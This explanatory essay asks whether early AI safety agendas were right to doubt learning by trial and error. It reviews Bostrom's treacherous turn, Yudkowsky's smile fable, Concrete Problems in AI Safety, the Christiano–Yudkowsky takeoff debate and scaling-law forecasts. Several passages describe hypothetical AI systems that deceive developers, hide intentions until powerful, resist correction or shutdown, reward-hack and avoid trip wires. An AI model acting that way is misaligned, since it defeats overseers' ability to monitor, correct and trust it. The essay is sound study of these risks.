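# Smooth scaling curves and emergent abilities as evidence on early assumptions about AI takeoff

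## What did the safety agendas of 2014 to 2016 assume about trial and error?

In AI safety research, "takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow depending on its length. Much of the interest in that length comes from a worry about trial and error. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by flying them, studying the crashes and changing the next design. This method may not work for machines more capable than the people who build them, and if it doesn't, much safety work has to happen before such machines exist.

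The first technical research agendas on AI safety, published between 2014 and 2016, made different assumptions about trial and error, sometimes without stating them. Some relied on the no-iteration premise that people must largely solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend) before the first very powerful AI, because they will not be able to correct failures at that point. Others relied on the iterate-as-you-go premise that safety problems show up early in weaker systems, and that researchers can study and fix them from one system to the next. In 2016 both premises were close to guesses. The training of ever larger AI models since 2020 has produced evidence about them, but far more about some parts than others.

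Most of that evidence concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a great many adjustable values. To train one, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each value slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Loss alone gives little idea of whether a model can solve an equation or repair a program, so researchers also score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

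### The case against relying on tests

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, laid out the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They had in mind an AI of unknown design that might be ten or a hundred years away, so they hardly discussed neural networks. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They did not accept apparent good behaviour as grounds for believing that a particular system is aligned, and they asked what could justify that belief.

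One of their reasons was an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. An evolutionary algorithm, set the task of producing a circuit that oscillates, produced one that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter system to find many more such solutions, including ones its programmers could not have imagined, and they judged testing plus a gut feeling insufficient "even if the testing is extensive".

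Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding of the system, meaning an exact statement of the problem it is supposed to solve and an account of why it should solve that problem. Their example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe made a careful argument that no mechanism could play chess, since the opponent's replies do not follow by necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search backwards through the tree of possible moves. Nobody can run that search in full, but it defines what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence still lacked a comparable description. They granted that application has often come before theory in the history of technology, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

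They still left some of the work for later. They said that explaining why a practical system works would have to wait until practical systems existed, and they were willing to leave part of the research to early smarter-than-human systems if people could trust those systems enough. They also called mistakes in early AI systems "inevitable", so one of the agenda's three challenges is to build systems that cooperate with programmers who are trying to improve them. In 2014, correcting a program meant shutting it down and editing the source code. A much more capable system could resist correction by acquiring hardware, rewriting its software or creating subagents. It would by default have a reason to resist, because a version of itself with different goals would not serve its present ones.

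Soares and Fallenstein used "corrigible" for reasoning that lacks this resistance, and they had no satisfactory way to produce it. They could not solve even a toy version of the problem, which was to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to press the button itself or to keep others away from it. Penalising deception looked hopeless too, since an agent could look for manipulations that the wording of the penalty didn't cover. Their position therefore leaves room for iteration on almost everything except corrigibility, which has to work before anyone can use it to repair the rest.

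Soares and Fallenstein cite chapter 8 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), "Is the default outcome doom?", for the claim that AI systems would have incentives to deceive. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, describes the chapter as the most important in the book. In it, Bostrom tells a story that begins with years of gradual progress. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators find in each case that the controlling AI judged badly. Smarter systems make fewer such errors, so the public concludes from real statistics that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and sees its behaviour improve with each increase in intelligence. The group lets it out, and it turns on them. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn,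 in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

The weak point of the sandbox is in a passage that Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes from the book. Good behaviour is the way out of the box for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. One can put this in terms of odds. After a good test, an observer's odds that the system is safe equal the earlier odds multiplied by

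P(good test | safe) / P(good test | unsafe).

If an unsafe system would pass a test almost as often as a safe one, the ratio of those pass rates is near 1, and a pass is almost no evidence that the system is safe. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the unsafe system can pass every time with the same strategy.

Bostrom extends the point to learning from failures. An AI that expects its builders to give the next system similar goals might not mind being terminated. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it draw a false lesson and trust its successor more. He also describes a treacherous turn that begins without deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy is helpful and earns money until it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's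 review of the book, concludes that developers get one chance to choose an AI's final goals well and must work out how to control it before they turn it on, because afterwards it will resist changes to those goals.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, no AI ever tries to deceive its developers and does it badly enough for them to notice. If real systems go through a stage where this happens, and it lasts a while, developers could learn from the failed attempts by trial and error.

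Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the argument in a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and MIRI's abridged transcript is titled *AI Alignment*. He told a fable about an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, which he said was not meant as the most likely outcome. At first the AI can only produce smiles by making people happy. The programmers upgrade it, and it proposes injecting people with heroin. They add a penalty for administering drugs, which seems to solve the problem. After another upgrade, the AI sees that it could alter brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. It can also now predict that the programmers would edit its goals if they knew, so it keeps behaving as they expect. Then it becomes much smarter, either by improving its own code or because Google buys the company and adds 100,000 processors, and it no longer needs to hide its intentions.

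Yudkowsky concluded from this that penalties fail because the AI moves to the nearest strategy the penalty does not cover, and that a wider range of options gives it more such strategies. He also argued that testing an AI while it is less intelligent than its programmers cannot guarantee how it will behave once it is smarter. Someone who draws balls from a barrel, putting each one back, can estimate the share of black and white balls as precisely as they like, but the estimate is worthless for a second barrel that contains green balls. A smarter AI's behaviour likewise comes "from a different barrel", because it chooses among policies that were not available before.

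He also compared the problem to a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software in flight and build in ways to recover from errors, but a fault that blocks the updates loses the probe for good. "You may have only one shot," he said. The update channel plays the same role in this comparison as corrigibility does in the 2014 agenda. Yudkowsky conceded in passing that a field moves ahead when people can run the code they are arguing about. He thought, reasonably for 2016, that they might not be able to do this with thinking, self-modifying agents for some time.

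### Problems "ready for experimentation today"

A group at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley started from the code that people could run. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They thought that talk of misspecified goals in superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative, and that researchers would usually get further with practical problems in existing machine learning. They chose five and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might:

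- knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (negative side effects);
- disable its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking, meaning a high score by a route the designer did not intend);
- need more human judgement about what to throw away than anyone has time to give (scalable oversight);
- try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration);
- carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

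Amodei and colleagues suggest experiments for each problem. For side effects, an agent would move a block through a toy environment full of vases without being told to avoid breaking them. The layout would be random each time so that the agent could not memorise it. If a method made agents careful there, it would next be tested in real environments, and eventually in entirely new applications. This is about the clearest example of trial and error in the paper, though they never explicitly claim that trial and error would work for powerful AI.

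"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to addressing trial and error in its discussion of reward hacking. It says that in the simple systems of the day such problems might not occur, or people could correct them without much harm in "an iterative development process". Its example is an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. If the system goes wrong, the company loses some revenue and replaces it. The paper also warns that the problem may get worse with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer periods, and that an agent that has found an easy way to get a high reward will not be inclined to stop. It suggests "trip wires", deliberate vulnerabilities that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them, but adds that a capable enough agent could recognise a trip wire and avoid it. Bostrom had the same worry,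 but the paper does not draw his conclusion from it.

Amodei and colleagues treat the barrel problem statistically, as distributional shift. A model learns from inputs with one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on inputs with another, p\*. They wanted the model to often perform well on p\* and to detect when it is performing badly. A standard technique weights each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. The technique assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same under both distributions. Nobody can check this assumption with the data at hand, and when it is false the model may fail silently. The weights also become so erratic that the estimate is useless unless p₀ and p\* are close together. So the best-understood tool of 2016 failed in the case Yudkowsky had in mind, where the second barrel is very different.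 However, one of them had found in speech recognition that training on many kinds of data at once helped a system with kinds it had never encountered. This is a small piece of direct evidence that lessons can carry over, though it comes from a domain where failures do little harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is less committed to the premise that developers can fix problems as they go than its later reputation might suggest. It presents its focus as likely to be useful for both short- and long-term risks, and says the same basic difficulties will matter more as systems improve. It does not argue that failures will stay correctable. It notes that ad hoc fixes had dealt with many safety problems so far, but says the trend towards fully autonomous systems calls for a more unified approach. It does assume, with little argument, that work on a cleaning robot or a speech recogniser would teach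 people something about its much more powerful successors.

### Positions in between

MIRI produced a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues surveyed eight topics and noted that several overlap with the five in *Concrete Problems*. They were happy to use toy problems and existing techniques, but they set a stricter standard for solutions than Amodei and colleagues did. A method had to work for systems far more capable than any in existence, and they considered it unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. They reasoned that capability can make tests less informative. A program that learns to play a video game for points will exploit any glitch that yields points, and a smarter program finds more glitches.

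Taylor and colleagues therefore looked for guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". Conformal prediction, an existing statistical method, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which they considered inadequate where a single error could be disastrous. The phrase "after a certain period" allows for learning from early errors, but only while those errors are harmless.

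Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, held a position that fits neither premise neatly. In 2016 he thought there was a reasonable chance (more than 10%) of building what he called "prosaic" AI, which would reach human-level abilities by scaling up and refining familiar learning methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He thought researchers would still gain little by waiting to study the finished system. Having it in front of them might let them work several times faster, but it would not show them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand, because by assumption there would be no conceptual surprises in how it worked.

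He supported this with a bound. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on some unknown detail of the future system, and the most likely possibility has probability p. Researchers can assume that possibility now, and their work will apply with probability p. Knowing the detail in advance therefore speeds them up by a factor of at most 1/p. If the most likely design has a one-in-four chance, the gain is at most fourfold. The bound covers only details that people can list beforehand. Christiano believed that if prosaic AI arrived unexpectedly, things would probably go all right, but that the chance they wouldn't was unacceptably high, partly because anyone who skimped on precautions would gain an economic advantage. He agreed with MIRI that the work had to start early, but not that it needed a new theory of intelligence first.

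In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that was funding MIRI, tried to restate MIRI's case after more than a hundred hours of conversation and drafting. In the version it found most compelling, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough. On this argument, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to produce catastrophic misalignment, so such designers should expect a catastrophe.

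The foundation's lead on technical safety research accepted that people would at some point lose the chance to intervene in certain systems, and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. The disagreement was over whether those mistakes would stay hidden until then. The lead argued that if a lack of basic understanding creates many unknown problems, some of them are more likely to cause informative failures in earlier systems than all of them are to stay hidden until the most dangerous one. The lead made an exception for treacherous turns. The same assessment gave about a 10% chance that MIRI's most theoretical work, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

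Soares, replying on MIRI's behalf, thought a serious flaw would usually not end in catastrophe. More often, the system would fail to work, or it would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. He feared small early choices that are hard to undo. His example was a decision about text strings in the programming language C, made in the early 1970s, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought a careful team might well see that its system was misaligned but fail to find a fix in any reasonable time. On this account, trial and error reveals the failure but is too slow, or starts too late, to repair it.

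### Three claims inside one dispute

"Can we learn safety by trial and error?" is too coarse a question to put to evidence. The documents disagree, or could disagree, about three things:

1. whether powerful abilities arrive suddenly;
2. whether people can still correct failures once the failures matter;
3. whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

These questions are logically separate, and the no-iteration premise does not need the pessimistic answer to all of them. It does need failures at the critical point to be uncorrectable, because otherwise people could learn from the powerful system itself, however abruptly it appeared. Beyond that, it needs only one of two conditions. Either abilities arrive so suddenly that there are no intermediate systems to learn from, or there are intermediate systems and people draw the wrong lessons from them. Bostrom's story is an example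 of the second, in which progress is gradual for decades and the long run of good results misleads everyone.

Yudkowsky said something close to this at Stanford. In MIRI's transcript, he separates several assumptions about capability: that AI can reach the abilities in question at all, that it can exceed human ability, and that gains can come quickly. He observed that most people find rapid gain the most controversial, but that it is "not necessarily the part that most of the disasters rely upon". This limits how much smooth progress could count against his argument, and he said it well before today's evidence of smooth progress existed, so it is not an excuse after the fact. His fable doesn't fully fit the remark, though. Even in the branch without a self-improving AI, a buyer adds 100,000 processors at once, which is also a sudden gain. If the AI instead improved a little each month while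 people watched, the fable would need more argument for why nobody catches its clumsy early attempts at concealment.

Making AI safe through trial and error works only if intermediate systems exist, they fail in ways that people notice, and the repairs keep working as abilities grow. Gradual progress ensures only the first of these conditions.

Sudden arrival is the easiest of the three claims to test, because training runs and benchmarks produce numbers. Testing whether repairs carry over is harder, since it takes a record of particular fixes and how they fared in later models. Testing whether people can correct failures at the critical point is harder still, because a past recovery shows only that people could correct that failure in a system of that strength. Even the claim about suddenness must be made more precise before it can be tested, since a jump above a trend is different from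 a short stretch of calendar time, and none of the agendas gave a number for either. Christiano gave a number for takeoff only in 2018, when he defined slow takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles.

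## What counts as abrupt progress, and what did each side predict?

The same progress can look smooth or abrupt, depending on what people plot, over what period, and how much they can see at the time. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ that starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but that people can measure only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about gains on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The AI improved at the same rate in both years, and anyone who later found the right quantity to plot could see that.

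### Jumps, steep rises and surprises

The mathematical definition of a jump, a change that skips the values in between, is of little use for AI. Companies release models months apart, so a graph of their scores moves in steps even if the research behind them advances steadily.

A rise can also be continuous and very steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. The comparison describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year.

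Surprise is a separate criterion because it depends on the observer. World output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that this growth can be called continuous, because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous, because on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution arrived without warning.

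It also matters when the abrupt change happens. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the sudden emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities) from an explosive aftermath. Sudden emergence would remove the intermediate systems that people hoped to learn from by trial and error. With an explosive aftermath, people might have years to learn from such systems but no time to apply the lessons once AGI exists.

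### Two yardsticks

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, uses a measurable definition of discontinuity instead of the mathematical one. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from the past trend. Its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. The group uses judgement to decide how to extend the old trend, so two careful people can get different sizes from the same data.

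The usual test of takeoff speed comes from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. It would not count as slow on Bostrom's scale either, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he thinks AI safety researchers should rely on less.

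The two yardsticks can disagree about the same events. Suppose that AI output grows tenfold every year from almost nothing, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%:

| Year | AI output | All other output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 0.03 | 103.0 | 103.0 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 106.1 | 106.4 | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 109.3 | 112.3 | 6% |
| 4 | 30 | 112.6 | 142.6 | 27% |
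| 5 | 300 | 115.9 | 415.9 | 192% |

By AI Impacts' measure, years of earlier progress, AI output shows no discontinuity, since extending the first five figures would have given a forecast of 300 for year 5. By the same measure, total output grows as much in the last year as it would in about 36 years at the old 3% rate. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because total output nearly triples in the last year after growing by only 43% over the previous four. If AI output only tripled each year, total output would double during the four years in which AI caught up with everyone else, and only afterwards double in a single year, so the takeoff would count as slow. Christiano's definition therefore measures how steep the rise is, and a perfectly regular trend can count as either fast or slow.

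Christiano's threshold is demanding. When AI Impacts checked estimates of past world output, the only doublings that would have counted as fast were one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was slow by this standard. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance and later raised this to 40–50%, with nearly all of that probability on outcomes close to the threshold.

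### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so if many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. He claims that this applies to AI, because an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would also transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. He concludes that incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, not months or decades.

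He also put the argument in terms of money. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train an AI that could radically transform the world, and making enormous profits from it for six months.

The dispute is over the second claim, that a slightly worse version has almost as large an effect. Hardly anyone disputes that worse versions come first. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception and the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the best argument for the other side, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a few changes that would improve those abilities enormously could have been left unmade. AI developers constantly select for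 usefulness, so they will probably have already made any simple change that would make their systems far more useful.

Alexander draws the familiar lesson for safety work that only a slow takeoff gives people time to experiment on AIs slightly below human level. Christiano drew a weaker conclusion, telling Yudkowsky that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff would make early preparation more useful.

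### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021, after going through the essay passage by passage, Yudkowsky argued over it with Christiano on a chat server. He was willing to grant that precursors always exist, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

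Christiano's essay had also argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with a nuclear example to show that a continuous cause can have an effect that is abrupt for practical purposes. In a pile of uranium, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left if k is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start if k is 1.001. A 0.2% change in k therefore changes the final number of neutrons by a factor of several hundred million. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI would have a similar threshold, so the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

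A second kind of threshold lies in the AI's incentives, and it bears more directly on learning from failures. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. Once it can hide everything, it acts. Its ability to hide may have grown steadily, perhaps over only a couple of hours, but its behaviour changes all at once, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Yudkowsky expected operators to be pleased with an earlier, weaker system that partly understands the situation and avoids some of the things they would object to.

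His most general complaint was about hindsight, and he and Christiano tested it on the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players, which surprised many experts. In a later session with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, per year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was well ahead, at about 3,200 rating points above the 2012 programs by DeepMind's figures. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano at first called this five or six years ahead of schedule, but settled on about ten after allowing for extra hardware and generous ratings.

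Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the stone as a unit because it made the past look predictable. "Trend lines permit anything," he said. Christiano could answer that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He attributed the jump to DeepMind putting a large team on Go, after single programmers had done most of the earlier work. He thought such jumps happen where few people have been trying and become rarer as money comes in.

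Yudkowsky is right that a smooth curve found afterwards proves very little, and the same is true of a jagged one. A curve would be more useful as evidence if people had published it in advance, for a quantity they had already said was important. Even then, the choice of quantity matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, mostly because of models that reason at length before answering, but the fourth did not.

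### The trouble with measuring economic output

Christiano's measure has its own weakness, because powerful AI might not show up in economic statistics until too late. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual trend until AI bypassed the economy altogether. He said that designing a vaccine already took about a day, while getting permission to sell it took years. Similarly, he thought a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car but not get approval to sell it before the world ended. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who had joined the discussion, replied that much of the economy faces fewer such obstacles, including factories, logistics, chips and the research behind them.

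Daniel Kokotajlo, who compiled AI Impacts' list of precedents, gave a version of the objection that does not depend on regulation. He argued that what matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities cause both this and faster economic growth, but each may depend on different abilities and follow after a different delay. If new technology takes years to spread through the economy, while a hostile AI needs only to neutralise its opponents, the point of no return comes first. As a historical parallel, he pointed to European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

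Economists value output with a basket of goods, which can also hide large differences between technologies. If AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50% of what it did.

Christiano was not persuaded by Kokotajlo, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products, and so would have time to deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions existed. That is plausible for software. But a four-year doubling of output would be neither necessary nor sufficient for developers to learn safety by trial and error. They need systems that fail in informative ways and time to act on the failures, and they could have both while output grew by 3% a year. Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff partly by factors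 more closely related to this kind of learning, such as whether there are warning shots (visible failures that alert people to the danger) and how many actors are in the race.

### What each side expected to see first

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the length of takeoff than they seemed to. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expected roughly a couple of years, but he ruled out two hours because he thought an AI that could make that jump so fast would come years after one that needed two years. A two-year takeoff would therefore not refute Yudkowsky, and the more useful differences between their views concern the years before takeoff.

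| Before very powerful AI | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $10 trillion on the whole effort, including hardware | Probably far less | High |
| World output | Doubles in four years; a year of 10% growth is very likely | Stays close to its usual track | High, but only Christiano can win early |
| Coding tools | Value rises steadily from a low start | Stagnation or a sudden leap, neither of them surprising | Low |
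| Performance as models grow | Few large breaks in trend | More large breaks, in places nobody can name | High over many trends, low for any one |
| Competitors | Many firms on every promising path | Perhaps one team with an odd prototype | High, but late |
| Warning signs | A world visibly in upheaval | Precursors that people misread or cannot fix | Low; both expect some signs |

The clearest numbers were about investment. Yudkowsky said that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an outsider should start to suspect weakly that Christiano was right. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be twenty times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Most of the other rows are harder to use. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know much about the years before the end, and both men would start by extending current trends to answer short-term questions. So a benchmark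 that stays on trend for three years favours neither view. Apart from forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad, they had trouble finding anything to bet on, and Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could hardly claim a better track record unless his predictions differed from Christiano's.

They also agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both expected weaker systems to come before the dangerous one, and governments and institutions to respond badly. Both thought it fairly likely that alignment would be in a bad state when it mattered, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that he would find himself saying "oh no this is bad".

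Later evidence on investment has favoured Christiano's prediction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares later data with the models of Cotra and Davidson, who both expected gradual progress. They came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected training efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%, which means it tripled each year. Steady tripling is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, but it gives developers less time with each generation of systems than the gradualists had planned for.

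## How predictable is training loss, and what does it measure?

Yudkowsky's complaint that people find smooth curves in hindsight mostly doesn't apply to forecasts of training loss. Developers fit a curve to small models and record the loss it predicts for a large model before they train that model. At least one such forecast was accurate across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. But loss measures average error on web text, and a low error is not in itself what people in the safety dispute fear.

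### From small runs to a forecast

The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. An average loss of 2 roughly corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4).

A forecast takes four steps:

1. Choose a recipe, meaning a type of network, a source of data and rules for the training settings.
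2. Train small models with several different amounts of compute and record the final loss of each.
3. Fit a curve through the results.
4. Read off the loss at the much larger amount of compute planned for the real run.

The usual curve is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the final loss. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure of the next word after "She opened the door and saw". A is the loss above E at one unit of compute, and α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows.

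Suppose that α is 0.05, the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.2, so that 0.5 of it lies above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies this excess by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which lowers the loss to 2.15. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining excess, so halving the excess takes about a million times the compute. Progress along the curve is regular, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less.

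### Kaplan, Chinchilla and GPT-4

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable values). They used up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When no other factor was limiting, loss fell as a power of model size (exponent −0.076), dataset size (−0.095) and efficiently used compute (−0.050). The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network made little difference to loss.

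These formulas have no minimum loss, so the 11% applies to the whole loss. Loss can't keep falling this way forever, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their laws would fail. They recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models, with only a little more data. At around 10²⁴ operations, their compute law would predict a lower loss than their data law says is possible with so little text. They considered the estimate uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

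Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. This turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the error to the training schedule. Training normally makes large adjustments early and small ones at the end, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models and treated half-finished runs as complete short ones. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, and the relationship between compute and loss bends slightly at larger sizes.

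Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for N parameters and D tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test. The exact coefficients are less reliable than the general advice. Hoffmann and colleagues put one exponent derived from this formula between 0.454 and 0.455, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of their data, disputes their confidence intervals.

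The best-known forecast of a model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results from it, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve levels off at a minimum loss as compute grows. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. Outsiders can't check the details because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute.

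Whether the curve has a floor matters a good deal. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published fits and finds exponents near 0.05 in nearly all those without a floor. For the GPT-4 curve, a fit without a floor gives 0.067, while one with a floor gives 0.120 and matches the points far better. The Chinchilla formula implies an exponent of about 0.154 if developers divide compute well between parameters and data (0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62). The fits use different text, so the comparison is rough:

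| Fit | α | Removed by 10 times the compute | Removed by 100 times | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 laws (whole loss) | 0.050 | 11% | 21% | about 1,000,000 times |
| GPT-4 curve (loss above floor) | 0.120 | 24% | 42% | about 320 times |
| Chinchilla formula (loss above floor) | 0.154 | 30% | 51% | about 90 times |

### How far the forecasts reach

The Marin team, which publishes its models and methods, has since made a forecast that outsiders can check. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a prediction in advance for the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and came within 0.2%. That figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because most of the loss is an irreducible floor. Under the Chinchilla formula, 0.2% of the total loss would be about 1.2% of the part above the floor,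 which is still a small error, equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 8%.

Other forecasts are less accurate. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers extended a fit from models of 14 and 30 million parameters to models of up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, though they considered the result a clean transfer. At the 2020 exponent, lowering loss by that much takes nearly five times the compute. *InfoLaw* (2026) studies training on repeated text of mixed quality. There, the traditional law, fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, predicts lower losses at high compute than larger models reach. This error matters more as developers run short of fresh, good text.

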